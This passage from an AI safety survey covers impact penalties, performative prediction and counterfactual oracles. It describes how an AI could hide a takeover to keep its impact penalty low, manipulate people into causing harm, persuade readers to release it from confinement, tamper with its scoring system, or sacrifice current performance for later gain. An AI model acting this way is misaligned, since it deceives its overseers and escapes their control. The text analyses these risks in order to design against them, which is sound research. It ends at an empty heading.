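The scheme fails in several cases. If Alice and Bob are robots that can see each other, each has to act as if the other were off while watching it move, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behaviour to become undefined. Even if they aren't robots, Alice's penalty covers only worlds in which Bob is off. *High impact from low impact continued* acknowledges that she could build a machine that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something entirely different if he is on. Her penalty would be low even though Bob is in fact on and the machine would therefore not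 give the right coordinate.

Readers of the original post, *High impact from low impact*, also noticed that Alice's comparison leaves out any harm that would arrive after the collision, because she plans for a world that the asteroid is about to hit. One reader imagined an AI that funds itself with a Ponzi scheme, choosing customers who won't want their money back before the asteroid hits. In reply to Armstrong's 2017 post on the paper, Kosoy objected that an AI that has to work out the physics for itself might find a "correct" coordinate that influences the world in a way nobody intended.

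Armstrong tried to fix this in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*. Alice would have to define low impact using only events whose probability changes by a factor of less than 100 depending on whether Bob is on. Armstrong assumed that aiming the laser correctly would cut the odds of a collision by a factor of about ten, which is within the limit. But a reader pointed out that the same limit would permit a hundredfold increase in the chance of nuclear war. Armstrong accepted that this might be a fatal flaw, and suggested a limit of two with an exemption for the asteroid.

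### Restraining other people

People respond to what an AI does, and under this baseline their responses count as the AI's impact. Yudkowsky's examples include an AI that cures cancer and then keeps the world's death rate where it would have been without the AI, and one that alters its programmers so that they behave as if it had done nothing. Turner calls an agent *clingy* if it limits other people's effects on the world as well as its own. Clinginess is a form of interference, but in these examples the agent itself set off the changes it tries to stop.

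An AI could also try to keep its penalty, R, low by hiding what it does. In the discussion of Armstrong's 2013 proposal, a commenter described an AI that makes one paperclip and then takes over the universe carefully enough that nobody finds out. Armstrong answered that the AI would know about the takeover even if people didn't, so R would still include it. The commenter replied that R only has to be smaller than the value of the paperclip. A heavier penalty makes the cover-up less attractive, but it also makes the AI less likely to produce the paperclip at all.

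Turner's remedy was to stop penalizing the agent for other people's choices. In a simple version, the agent does nothing in the comparison world, but people act as if it had carried out its plan. Their changes of mind then occur in both worlds and add nothing to the penalty. This fails if the agent's actions change what people are able to do. Suppose a person can break a vase only after the agent has pushed it to the left, and then decides to break it. In the comparison world, the agent never pushed the vase, so the vase stays intact and the agent is penalized for the person's decision.

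For each step of the plan, the full version compares a world in which the agent stops just after that step with one in which it stops just before. It penalizes effects that appear only in the first world and also happen when the agent completes the plan. The second condition means that an agent that pushes a vase off a table and then catches it isn't penalized for breaking it, since the vase would break only if the agent stopped halfway.

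According to Turner, this penalizes the agent for its own effects and not for other people's, which ends the clinginess but creates an incentive to manipulate. The agent can threaten or persuade people into doing the damage without being penalized for it. Turner found no value-neutral way to distinguish forcing someone to break a vase at gunpoint from doing something after which they decide to break it. A commenter on the post suggested a trade-off: the step-by-step comparison discourages offsetting but permits manipulation, while comparison with an agent that never acted does the reverse.

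Inaction rollouts change this trade-off. If the rollouts include people's responses, the penalty counts those responses once, when the agent acts, and the agent gains nothing by suppressing them afterwards. It still has a reason to prefer actions that provoke little response, such as those nobody will notice.

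## Predictions that change what they predict

A system that only publishes forecasts can affect the world only through people's responses to them. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2026) give two hospital examples. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, which makes the prediction come true. If a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be back, the hospital may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, which makes the prediction false.

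As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still be correct. Suppose a published forecast ŷ leads to the outcome R(ŷ), with both numbers between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast, so at least one forecast will come true after it is published.

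Grunberg and Modigliani also distinguished public predictions from private ones, which do not influence events. After a private prediction, events go as they would have if the predictor had done nothing. Machine learning researchers left private predictions out of their definitions when they took up the problem.

### Risk, stability and optimality

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, supplied the framework that the field still uses. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Once somebody deploys the model, people react, and the data that result have a distribution P(θ). The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a data point z. The *performative risk* is the average loss on the data that the model's own deployment produces:

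PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from P(θ)

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk:

θ_PO = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from P(θ)

It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that it produces:

θ_PS = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from P(θ_PS)

The search for an optimal model tests each candidate on the data that candidate would bring about, while the search for a stable model keeps the data fixed across candidates. A developer who retrains a stable model on fresh data therefore gets the same model back.

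Repeated retraining means fitting a model to the current data, deploying it, collecting new data and fitting again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The letters have new meanings here. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift when the parameters move by one unit. The loss must curve upwards in the parameters by at least γ, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change with the data or the parameters. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1.

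Without these assumptions, retraining can go on forever. In one of their examples, an event never happens if the forecast is 1/2 or more and always happens if it is less. Retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0, and no stable forecast exists.

Performative risk, stability and optimality are all defined using data that some deployed model has produced, so none of them refers to a world without the model. In a case study of loan applicants who alter their finances to suit a bank's classifier, Perdomo and colleagues use a "baseline" distribution from before deployment, but only to calculate how the applicants' data will look afterwards. They still measure a model's error on the altered data.

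### A variable for deployment

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, put the missing world back with a variable D. It is 1 if people receive the predictions and 0 if nobody publishes them. They can then define the *deployment effect* of a model on an outcome Y:

τ(θ) = E[Y | do(D = 1, θ)] − E[Y | do(D = 0)]

The notation "do" means that somebody sets the variable, as in an experiment, instead of observing it. They also define a *retraining effect*, the change in the average outcome when a new model replaces the deployed one, and a *baseline predictor*, which estimates the outcome each person would have if nobody deployed the system.

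A warning system needs the baseline predictor because its purpose is to identify people who would be harmed without a warning. Boeken and colleagues simulate what happens when developers use ordinary retraining instead. Before deployment, about half the people have a bad outcome. The system then flags everyone whose predicted risk is above 50%, they all get help that always works, and the rate of bad outcomes falls to about 1 in 33. The developers retrain on these results, in which the people at highest risk did well. The new model rates those people as safe, so nobody helps them, and bad outcomes rise again.

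The deployment effect is hard to estimate once the system is running, because developers can no longer collect data from the world without it. Boeken and colleagues show that, without a randomised experiment, developers need to record a set of variables both with and without deployment, and to assume that these variables account for all of the system's influence on the outcome. For example, if warnings affect patients only through their treatment, treatment records from before and after deployment may be enough.

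### A forecast of a bank run

Consider a newspaper that can publish a forecast p, its probability that a bank will suffer a run. The numbers in this example are invented. With no forecast, the chance of a run is 0.2. If the paper publishes p, depositors react, and the chance becomes

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

A forecast of 0 reassures depositors and lowers the chance of a run to 0.1, so it is not the same as silence. The function f does not include the chance of a run when no forecast is published, which is 0.2. Someone who knew only f could find the stable and optimal forecasts but could not tell whether publishing either one made a run more likely than staying silent.

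The measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split its expected value into two parts:

expected error = [p − f(p)]² + f(p)·[1 − f(p)]

The first part is the forecast's inaccuracy. The second is the unpredictability of the event itself, which is largest when the chance of a run is 0.5. Three reasonable definitions of the right forecast now give different answers:

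| What makes the forecast right | Forecast | Chance of a run once published | Expected squared error | Deployment effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It matches what would happen with no forecast | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.196 | +0.06 |
| It matches what happens after publication (stable) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.3 |
| It has the lowest expected error (optimal) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| It has the lowest expected error (optimal) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.7 |

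A regulator with a confidential forecast would want 0.2, because that is the risk when depositors don't know about the forecast. Someone who reads the published forecast would want 0.5, the only figure that is still accurate once published. A forecaster whose pay depends on accuracy would choose 0 or 1. Each is off by 0.1, but publishing either one makes the outcome so much easier to predict that these two forecasts have the lowest total error. The self-consistent forecast of 0.5 has the highest expected error of any forecast.

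Judged by error alone, the forecaster also has no reason to prefer predicting 0 to predicting 1, although one halves the chance of a run and the other makes it more than four times as likely. Only the deployment effect distinguishes the two predictions, and calculating it requires the 0.2.

Retraining moves the forecast toward 0.5. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so retraining converges when ε < 1, and here ε is 0.8. Suppose the paper first publishes 0.2, the true figure before it published anything. The chance of a run becomes 0.26, so the paper publishes 0.26, and the chance becomes 0.308. After ten revisions, the forecast is about 0.47. Although the paper only corrected its forecast to fit the evidence at each step, it more than doubled the chance of a run.

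Perdomo and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the distance between stable and optimal models, and this bound shrinks as the model's influence weakens. In this example the bound is 0.8, which is of little use because forecasts only range from 0 to 1, and the actual distance is 0.5. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) makes the general point that stable models can be far from optimal, and gives conditions under which developers can minimise performative risk directly.

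Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide performative risk into *learning*, or predicting the current data well, and *steering*, or moving the data towards something easier to predict. Suppose the paper has settled on 0.5 and considers switching to 0. If depositors did not react, its expected error would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. Their reaction lowers it by 0.4, to 0.1, so the whole improvement comes from steering. But this division compares the new forecast with the one already in use, so it measures steering relative to depositors' present behaviour, which already includes their reaction to the forecast of 0.5.

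### Scoring rules that reward the wrong forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a reward. It is *strictly proper* if a forecaster who cannot influence the outcome gets the highest expected reward only by reporting honestly. Negative squared error and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper, and developers use a slightly different form of the logarithmic score to train language models.

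*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines whether these rules still reward honesty when forecasts influence outcomes. The paper calls a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen after making it, which in the bank example means 0.5. It shows that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases where only one forecast is self-consistent and a different forecast scores higher. This can happen even when the world dampens the forecast's influence.

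For smooth scoring rules and a broad class of randomly drawn, smooth responses to the forecast, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. Moving slightly away from a self-consistent forecast barely reduces its accuracy but usually changes how predictable the outcome is, so the forecaster can score better by moving in the direction that makes the outcome more predictable.

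Oesterheld and colleagues estimated the size of the problem by simulating 948 random cases in which the probabilities of five outcomes depended linearly on the forecast, which was scored by squared error. On average, the straight-line distance from the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 to the probabilities it brought about and 0.15 to the self-consistent forecast. These toy cases show that large errors are possible even when a forecast has little influence on the outcome, but they don't show how large the errors would be in practice.

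For events with two outcomes, a special scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes, provided there is a known limit on how strongly the world responds to the prediction. But the rule must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2, and they prove that every rule with the same guarantee has this defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can give the guarantee.

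Even with the two-outcome repair, the forecaster still prefers some outcomes to others. In Oesterheld and colleagues' own bank-run example, the self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The repaired rule favours a forecast close to either the lowest or the highest, depending on how the rule is designed. A forecaster could therefore be almost perfectly honest and still have an incentive to bring about the panic.

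### Removing the incentive to steer

One remedy is to hold the world's response fixed while choosing the forecast, and update the response afterwards. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this leads to self-consistent forecasts, or close to them, in repeated retraining, some other learning methods and prediction markets with many small traders. The forecaster has no goal that favours one of these forecasts over another, so which one it reaches depends on where it starts. In their bank example, retraining ends at 0.1 from any starting forecast below 0.6 and at 0.9 from any above it.

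This makes forecasts honest, but they can still cause harm. In the invented example, the only honest published forecast makes a run two and a half times as likely as publishing no forecast would. Perdomo (2025) concludes more generally in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that forecasters can always find accurate predictions of social events efficiently, but that these predictions are often undesirable.

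Forecasters can also predict what will happen given how people respond. Boeken and colleagues (2025) give the example of a Covid forecast. If predicting many cases leads to social distancing, which prevents them, and predicting few cases leads to no distancing and many cases, then neither prediction can be right. But a forecaster can still correctly predict many cases without distancing and few cases with it. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response it is conditioned on. In a bank run, that response is depositors withdrawing their money, which is nearly the same as the run itself, so a conditional forecast would tell readers little.

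Conditional forecasts also create a new opportunity for manipulation. Suppose a decision-maker wants some event to happen and picks whichever option has the higher forecast. The true chances are 0.5 for option A and 0.25 for option B. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, the decision-maker picks A and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for A, the decision-maker picks B, the expected error falls to about 0.19, and the lie goes undiscovered because A is never tried.

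Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent this:

- **Paying for results.** The forecaster's reward is the benefit that the decision-maker gets. Misleading the decision-maker then no longer pays, but somebody has to put a number on what the decision-maker wants.
- **Scoring only the inaccuracy.** Boeken and colleagues estimate the first part of the expected error and ignore the unpredictability of the event. In the bank example, 0.5 would then have an error of 0, and both 0 and 1 would have an error of 0.01. The estimate needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast and conditions, so the paper would need several similar banks.
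- **Setting forecasters against each other.** Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives each forecaster its own score minus the average score of its rivals. Steering the decision-maker towards an easier question helps the rivals equally, so it gains nothing. In toy experiments, training on this objective also removed manipulation that models had already learned. The main proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities.
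- **Auditing.** Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a model with two outcomes and finds a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation.

Counterfactual oracles avoid the problem differently. Their designers score an answer only when nobody has read it, so the best answer in the bank example would be 0.2.

### Deployment in the newest work

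*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) still use the 2020 formulas to define stability and optimality. The survey includes an initial data distribution, but it only supplies the first model's training data and appears in neither definition.

Kehrenberg and colleagues also point out that in the basic framework, the world reacts to each model as if it were the first anyone had deployed. Adding a no-model case would therefore not by itself distinguish a town that never had forecasts from one that has just lost them. Some extensions of the framework do keep track of history.

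Much recent theory is about finding stable models when predictions strongly influence outcomes. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the usual assumption of weak influence "patently false in practice". For example, when doctors treat everyone above a risk threshold, outcomes change abruptly at that threshold. In such cases, a single stable model may not exist, or may be computationally intractable to find.

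Their solution is to choose at random among several models. In the earlier example, where retraining alternated between 0 and 1, a forecaster could publish 0.5 half the time and a figure just below it the other half. The event would then happen half the time, and no single forecast would fit the combined results noticeably better. Farina and Perdomo prove that a stable mixture always exists when the loss is convex, and that developers can find one with few deployments. But the mixture is stable only in comparison with other models, and that comparison still leaves out the option of deploying no model.

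Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, comes closer to a baseline by separating each outcome into a part that depends on the model and a "model-independent" part. In the bank example, the independent part is 0.1 and the feedback is 0.8p. Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to recover both. From the forecasts 0.2, 0.26 and 0.308, the forecaster could calculate that the feedback coefficient is 0.048/0.06 = 0.8 and that the independent part is 0.1. But 0.1 is the chance of a run after a forecast of *zero*. The chance with no forecast is 0.2, which the forecaster could not learn by studying its own forecasts, however long it did so.

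Experiments can have the same gap. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes detecting a forecast's influence before deployment by randomly assigning predictions of 0 or 1 and comparing the outcomes. In the bank example, comparing forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would show that forecasts affect the outcome. Without a group that gets no prediction, the comparison can't show whether a particular forecast is better or worse than making none.

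Some newer work does include that group. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, use past trials to estimate how a new diagnostic model would affect patients, and their example has a control arm in which doctors have no model. To connect the arms, they assume that when a model makes a "neutral prediction", such as deferring to the radiologist, doctors behave as if there were no model. This treats an idle system as an absent one, which may be wrong if radiologists have come to rely on the model to point out problems. The assumption is partly testable, because it is false if two models both defer on the same kind of patient and the outcomes differ.

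*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues instead for judging a model against an organisation's current practice, because once the model is in use, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Current practice is easier to measure, but it may already include the effects of earlier forecasts. If the newspaper has been publishing a forecast of 0.5 and switches to 0.3, the chance of a run falls from 50% to 34%, which looks like a success. But the chance would be 20% if the newspaper published nothing, so the new forecast still makes a run more likely than no forecast would.

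## Oracles scored only when nobody reads the answer

If every forecast is published, nobody can observe what happens when one is withheld. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a way to collect that evidence using an oracle, which they define as an AI that can only answer questions. Their oracle answers every question, but on a few random occasions a machine hides the answer from everyone and later scores it against the outcome. They call this an erasure event.

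Their main concern is manipulation. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible answer would get its readers to release it from confinement, and release would bring it more reward than anything else. An oracle whose reward depended on what happened after people read its answers would give such an answer. Switching it off before anyone reads would remove this incentive but leave it with nothing to gain from being right. Scoring it only when its answer is randomly erased before anyone reads it rewards accuracy without rewarding manipulation.

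### From question to score

1. Somebody asks about a quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. A random device decides whether an erasure, E, occurs.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and is off before people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

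The reward is therefore

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule, such as the negative squared error −(F − o)². A hidden answer influences nobody, so the rule rewards honesty. The best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the forecast.

Suppose erasures happen 1% of the time, an honest forecast would score 0.9 on average, and a message written to manipulate readers would score 0.1 as a forecast. The expected reward is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 for the honest forecast and 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 for the manipulative message. In the other 99% of cases, the message might persuade everyone who reads it, but the reward is fixed at zero. This argument assumes that the oracle can't tamper with the scoring system and isn't also seeking reward from later questions.

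Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. With no published forecast, the companies earn 25, 24 and so on down to 0. After publication, a company earns 70% of what it would have earned plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network trained only on erased episodes, so it learned to forecast profits when nobody reads the forecast, as the design intended. Its error on those episodes fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not, because each company then earns 30% more than forecast. For the company that would have earned 6, an accurate published forecast would have been 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

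### Erasure without a reward

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the design needed a reward at all. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answered that it doesn't. A sequence predictor receives a series of observations and forecasts the next one. In the counterfactual version, a special message e enters the series whenever an erasure happens, and the predictor always forecasts as if e had just arrived. If no information leaks out, then for any two predictions p and p′,

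P(x | h, e, p) = P(x | h, e, p′)

where h is the history so far and x is the next observation. Once an erasure has happened, the prediction makes no difference to what comes next.

Armstrong also suggested running the predictor with and without e, and using the difference between the two forecasts to estimate how manipulative a prediction could be. For the company above, the forecasts would be 6 and 10.5.

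The same idea extends to an AI that acts. Let b be something the AI must not influence, such as whether people know its prediction, and let â be a default action. The AI chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P(b = β | â) · E[S | b = β, a], summed over the possible values β

It evaluates each action as if b had turned out as it would have under the default. The objective therefore includes a comparison with doing nothing, and somebody again has to choose the default.

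Dai (2019) points out in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that, in ordinary machine learning terms, an erasure means the current question has become a training example. People may look at the question while they work out the correct answer, but not at the oracle's output. Learning continues for as long as the oracle is in use. Christiano described the same procedure under another name in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Training examples are chosen after the system has answered, so a system that can't predict the choice can't behave well only on the examples chosen for training. Christiano regards this as a formal guarantee that training and use look the same to the system. But the guarantee doesn't cover what happens afterwards, because the system learns only from outcomes that its answer could not influence.

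### The price of hidden answers

At an erasure rate of 1%, 100 questions yield one scored answer on average, and there is a 37% chance that they yield none. A network that needs 2,000 scored answers therefore needs about 200,000 questions. Raising the rate to 10% cuts this to 20,000. Either way, about 2,000 people ask a question and get no answer, but their share rises from one in a hundred to one in ten. Armstrong and O'Rourke plot their network's progress against erased episodes only, so their learning curve doesn't show the total number of questions needed.

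Several questions can share one erasure, so their answers are scored in a batch, but the proportion of answers scored stays the same. Slow outcomes add further delay, since the oracle can't learn from a forecast of profits in five years until those five years have passed.

Historical records are much easier to obtain, but Rubi and Johannes observe in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that they contain no cases in which the oracle's own prediction affected the outcome. A model trained on them could learn to forecast the world as it will be after people read the prediction, or as it would be without one, because both would fit the records equally well.

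### A world in which nobody was warned

Suppose a river authority asks an oracle how many homes a flood will damage next month. The oracle correctly answers that the flood will damage 200 homes if nobody is warned. Officials read the answer and put up barriers, and the flood damages 20 homes, so the answer is ten times too high as a forecast of what actually happened.

But the officials in the erased world know that they asked a question and got no answer. If they put up a few barriers just in case, the flood damages 80 homes in that world, and the oracle answers 80. The never-activated baseline had the same problem when engineers noticed that their AI had failed to start.

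When an answer is erased, the most natural reaction is to ask again, but Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid putting the question to a second oracle. If people did, the first oracle would estimate E(F | E₁), where people read the second oracle's answer. Its users want E(F | E₁, E₂), where both answers are hidden. In the river example, the second oracle would warn the officials, who would put up the barriers, and 20 homes would flood. The first oracle would therefore answer 20. Officials who read that might decide the barriers were unnecessary, and 200 homes would flood.

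Rubi and Johannes expect the rule to be hard to enforce, because operators want their answers and can rephrase the question. The oracle could instead assume that every repeat will also be hidden. But if 1% of answers are erased, the chance of three erasures in a row is one in a million, and the oracle's answer would describe officials who have been denied an answer three times.

The design works best for questions that readers can't affect, such as the path of a comet, because the outcome is the same whether or not anyone reads the answer. It also works for warnings, as long as people accept that one flood in a hundred will come without a warning, and for some rankings. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question *top answer preserving* if giving the answer doesn't change which answer is best. In their experiment, publishing the predictions raises every company's profit by 30%, so the oracle correctly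 identifies the most profitable company even though its profit estimates are too low.

An oracle scored only when nobody reads its answer is poorly suited to forecasts that must stay true once people have read them, such as how busy a road will be. It also can't predict whether a medical treatment will work unless somebody tests the treatment after the answer has been erased unread. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects more generally that anyone who has read the answer knows that its premise, that nobody would read it, is false, so the answer "describes the wrong world" whenever the outcome depends on what the reader believes. The objection seems right for the road forecast. But the river officials need to know what will happen if they do nothing, so a forecast for the world where nobody was warned is the one they need.

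### Oracles that learn from one another

Hiding one oracle's answer achieves little if another oracle's answer is public. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts a world in which nobody reads its own answer but everybody reads the other's.

For example, take the company that earns 6 without a forecast, and suppose investors react to whichever forecast they see in the way the experiment specified.

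1. The second oracle publishes 6. When the first oracle's answer is erased, the company earns 7.8, so the first oracle learns to answer 7.8.
2. When the second oracle's answer is erased, investors still see the 7.8. The company earns 4.2 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88, so the second oracle learns to answer 8.88.
3. The two forecasts keep rising towards 10.5.

That is the self-confirming forecast, and the two oracles reach it even though each learns only from cases where nobody read its answer. Neither gains anything by steering investors, so they still have no incentive to manipulate. But their answers no longer describe a world without forecasts, and if several forecasts would confirm themselves, nothing ensures that the oracles settle on a harmless one.

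If a shared random draw erased every oracle's answer at once, both forecasts would return to 6. Rival companies would have to agree to share the draw and lose their answers together. The draw also wouldn't cover human analysts and trading programs, which make forecasts too. Rubi and Johannes doubt that anyone can clearly distinguish oracles from other predictors.

They consider two other counterfactuals. In one, oracles can't exist at all. This removes the feedback, but nobody knows how to train for it, because no random draw can produce a world without oracles in which to score the answers. In the other, a simple program with fixed forecasts replaces the oracle. If the program always said 6, the oracle would answer 7.8. The feedback then stops after one round, and the designers have to choose the program.

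### Answers from a hostile future

Dai describes a danger called reward takeover. The automated system scores the oracle against a record of what happened. If the question is about the distant future, a hostile AI may control that record by the time the system reads it. Suppose somebody asks the oracle for the text of the most cited AI safety paper ten years from now. In the erased world, the hostile AI could make that text a message that would help it, or an AI like it, take power today. An oracle that forecast the text accurately would output the message, and 99% of the time people would read it.

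The hostile AI would gain nothing in its own world, where the oracle's answer stayed hidden. It would be making a sacrifice there to benefit an AI in a world where the erasure never happened, and theories of rational choice disagree about whether an agent should do that. So the attack can work only if a hostile AI arises in time, controls the record and concludes that it should make the sacrifice.

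Designers can make it less likely with short deadlines and short answers. An oracle that gives a single number for next week's rainfall has little time for a takeover and little room for a message. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts the AI to a list of answers its designers believe are safe. A counterfactual oracle could use such a list too, but it could then no longer write long research papers, which may be the most valuable thing to ask for.

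### What the network has actually learned

A neural network trained on erased episodes only has to score well on them, and many different networks could do so. One might forecast what happens when nobody reads its answer. Another might forecast whatever the scoring system will record, and tamper with that system if it could. The two behave identically in every episode where tampering is impossible.

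Turner raised this in the discussion of Dai's post, arguing that the score comes from a physical machine that a capable oracle would have a reason to attack. Dai first replied that a protected memory and a simple distance calculation leave little to attack. Christiano added that gradient descent, the standard training method, doesn't select for tampering. Dai then noticed that a network that really minimises the distance between its answer and the outcome can also do so by changing the outcome. Designers need a network that treats the outcome as beyond its influence even when it isn't, which Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

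Another participant asked whether a network might do worse on the current question to do better on later ones. Some training methods would encourage this, such as one that scrambled the network after every failure and kept it after every success, because networks that arranged their own future successes would survive longest. Christiano replied that most methods in use are known to optimise each episode separately, at least roughly. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, thought that networks with longer-term aims might still emerge if they were easier for training to find. The participants argued from how the algorithms work and offered no experiments.

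Even a network that represents the right counterfactual may not be safe. Rubi and Johannes compare it to a person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman. The person knows the fight is fictional but may still pick the answer that impresses their friends. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle *consequence-blind* if it ignores every connection between its prediction and the world. They think a counterfactual oracle is safer than an ordinary one only to the extent that its training makes it consequence-blind, and they know of no training method that reliably does.

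### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

The Scientist AI programme at the research organisation LawZero tries to get this indifference through training instead of by hiding answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out the basic plan of training a network towards the probabilities that follow from its data and prior assumptions. Each question then has only one correct answer, unless the conditional probability is undefined, so the network can't select among several correct answers.

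Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, draw on the counterfactual oracle but change the question put to the AI during training. They would ask how probable an event is if the AI *were* to output some answer q, for many values of q. Training receives no information about whether a prediction led to good or bad results. They call this property consequence invariance. They acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is an open problem.

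Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn the property into mathematics. Let σ be any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such σ and every question about y given x. If two futures are mirror images as far as the prior is concerned, the predictor has to treat them as mirror images too.

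One example is a point that moves one step left or right at a time. Whatever chance of a right step the predictor announces, between 25% and 75%, becomes the true chance, so requiring accuracy doesn't limit steering. But the predictor can't steer the point towards position 5, because it would have to announce 75% everywhere to the left of 5, including at both 3 and −3. Swapping left and right is an allowed relabelling, which means the forecasts at 3 and −3 must add up to 100%. The predictor *can* steer towards 0, by announcing 25% at 3 and 75% at −3, because 0 is its own mirror image, so the symmetries in the prior prevent only steering that would break them.

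Bengio and colleagues require this invariance of the training process, not of every half-trained network, and they say it is hard to test from behaviour. They prove that the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most C · R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that both are small, but neither can be computed directly in practice. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The proof covers a single predictor, and the researchers leave interactions between several to future work, so it doesn't settle the problem of oracles that learn from one another.

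These predictors still have to give an answer that people will read. Bengio and colleagues want the figure to remain correct after publication. If several figures would, separate software chooses among them by written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm. Heitzig would remove this choice by reporting a range. Under certain conditions, including that a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, the range runs from the outcome if people had no information to the self-confirming forecast that repeated asking would reach. For the bank in the newspaper example, the range would be 0.2 to 0.5.

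The table applies each approach to the company that earns 6 when nobody sees a forecast. The last row assumes that investors react to a range as they would to its midpoint.

| Approach | What "no influence" means | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and O'Rourke | Nobody reads the answers that earn a reward | 6 |
| Fornasiere and colleagues | Training gets no feedback about the effects of predictions | 4.2 + 0.6q, for each hypothetical forecast q |
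| Bengio and colleagues | Training treats futures that the prior can't tell apart alike | 10.5 |
| Heitzig | The oracle has no choice between self-confirming answers | 6 to 10.5 |

Only the counterfactual oracle removes the answer's influence on people. The other approaches allow that influence but try to keep the AI from choosing an answer because of it.

Bengio and colleagues' design returns to an inaction baseline when deciding whether to release an answer. A guardrail compares the predicted chance of a specified harm H if the system publishes the answer with the chance if it publishes "no prediction". It withholds the answer if publishing would raise the log-odds of H, which are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, by at least a set threshold α. If publishing a flood forecast would raise the chance of a dangerous panic from 0.5% to 1%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.7, so a guardrail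 with α = 0.5 would withhold the forecast.

Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is cautious and leads to inaction. They say that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis. The flood is such a case. If the designers defined H as panic alone, the guardrail would prevent the panic and leave 200 homes to flood.

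## Measuring what deployed predictors and recommenders change

Bengio and colleagues' guardrail compares an answer with silence before anyone reads the answer. But search engines, hospital risk models and social media feeds are already running, and people have adapted to them. Researchers measuring what such a system changes can use the observable present as a baseline or try to reconstruct a world without the system.

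### Performative power

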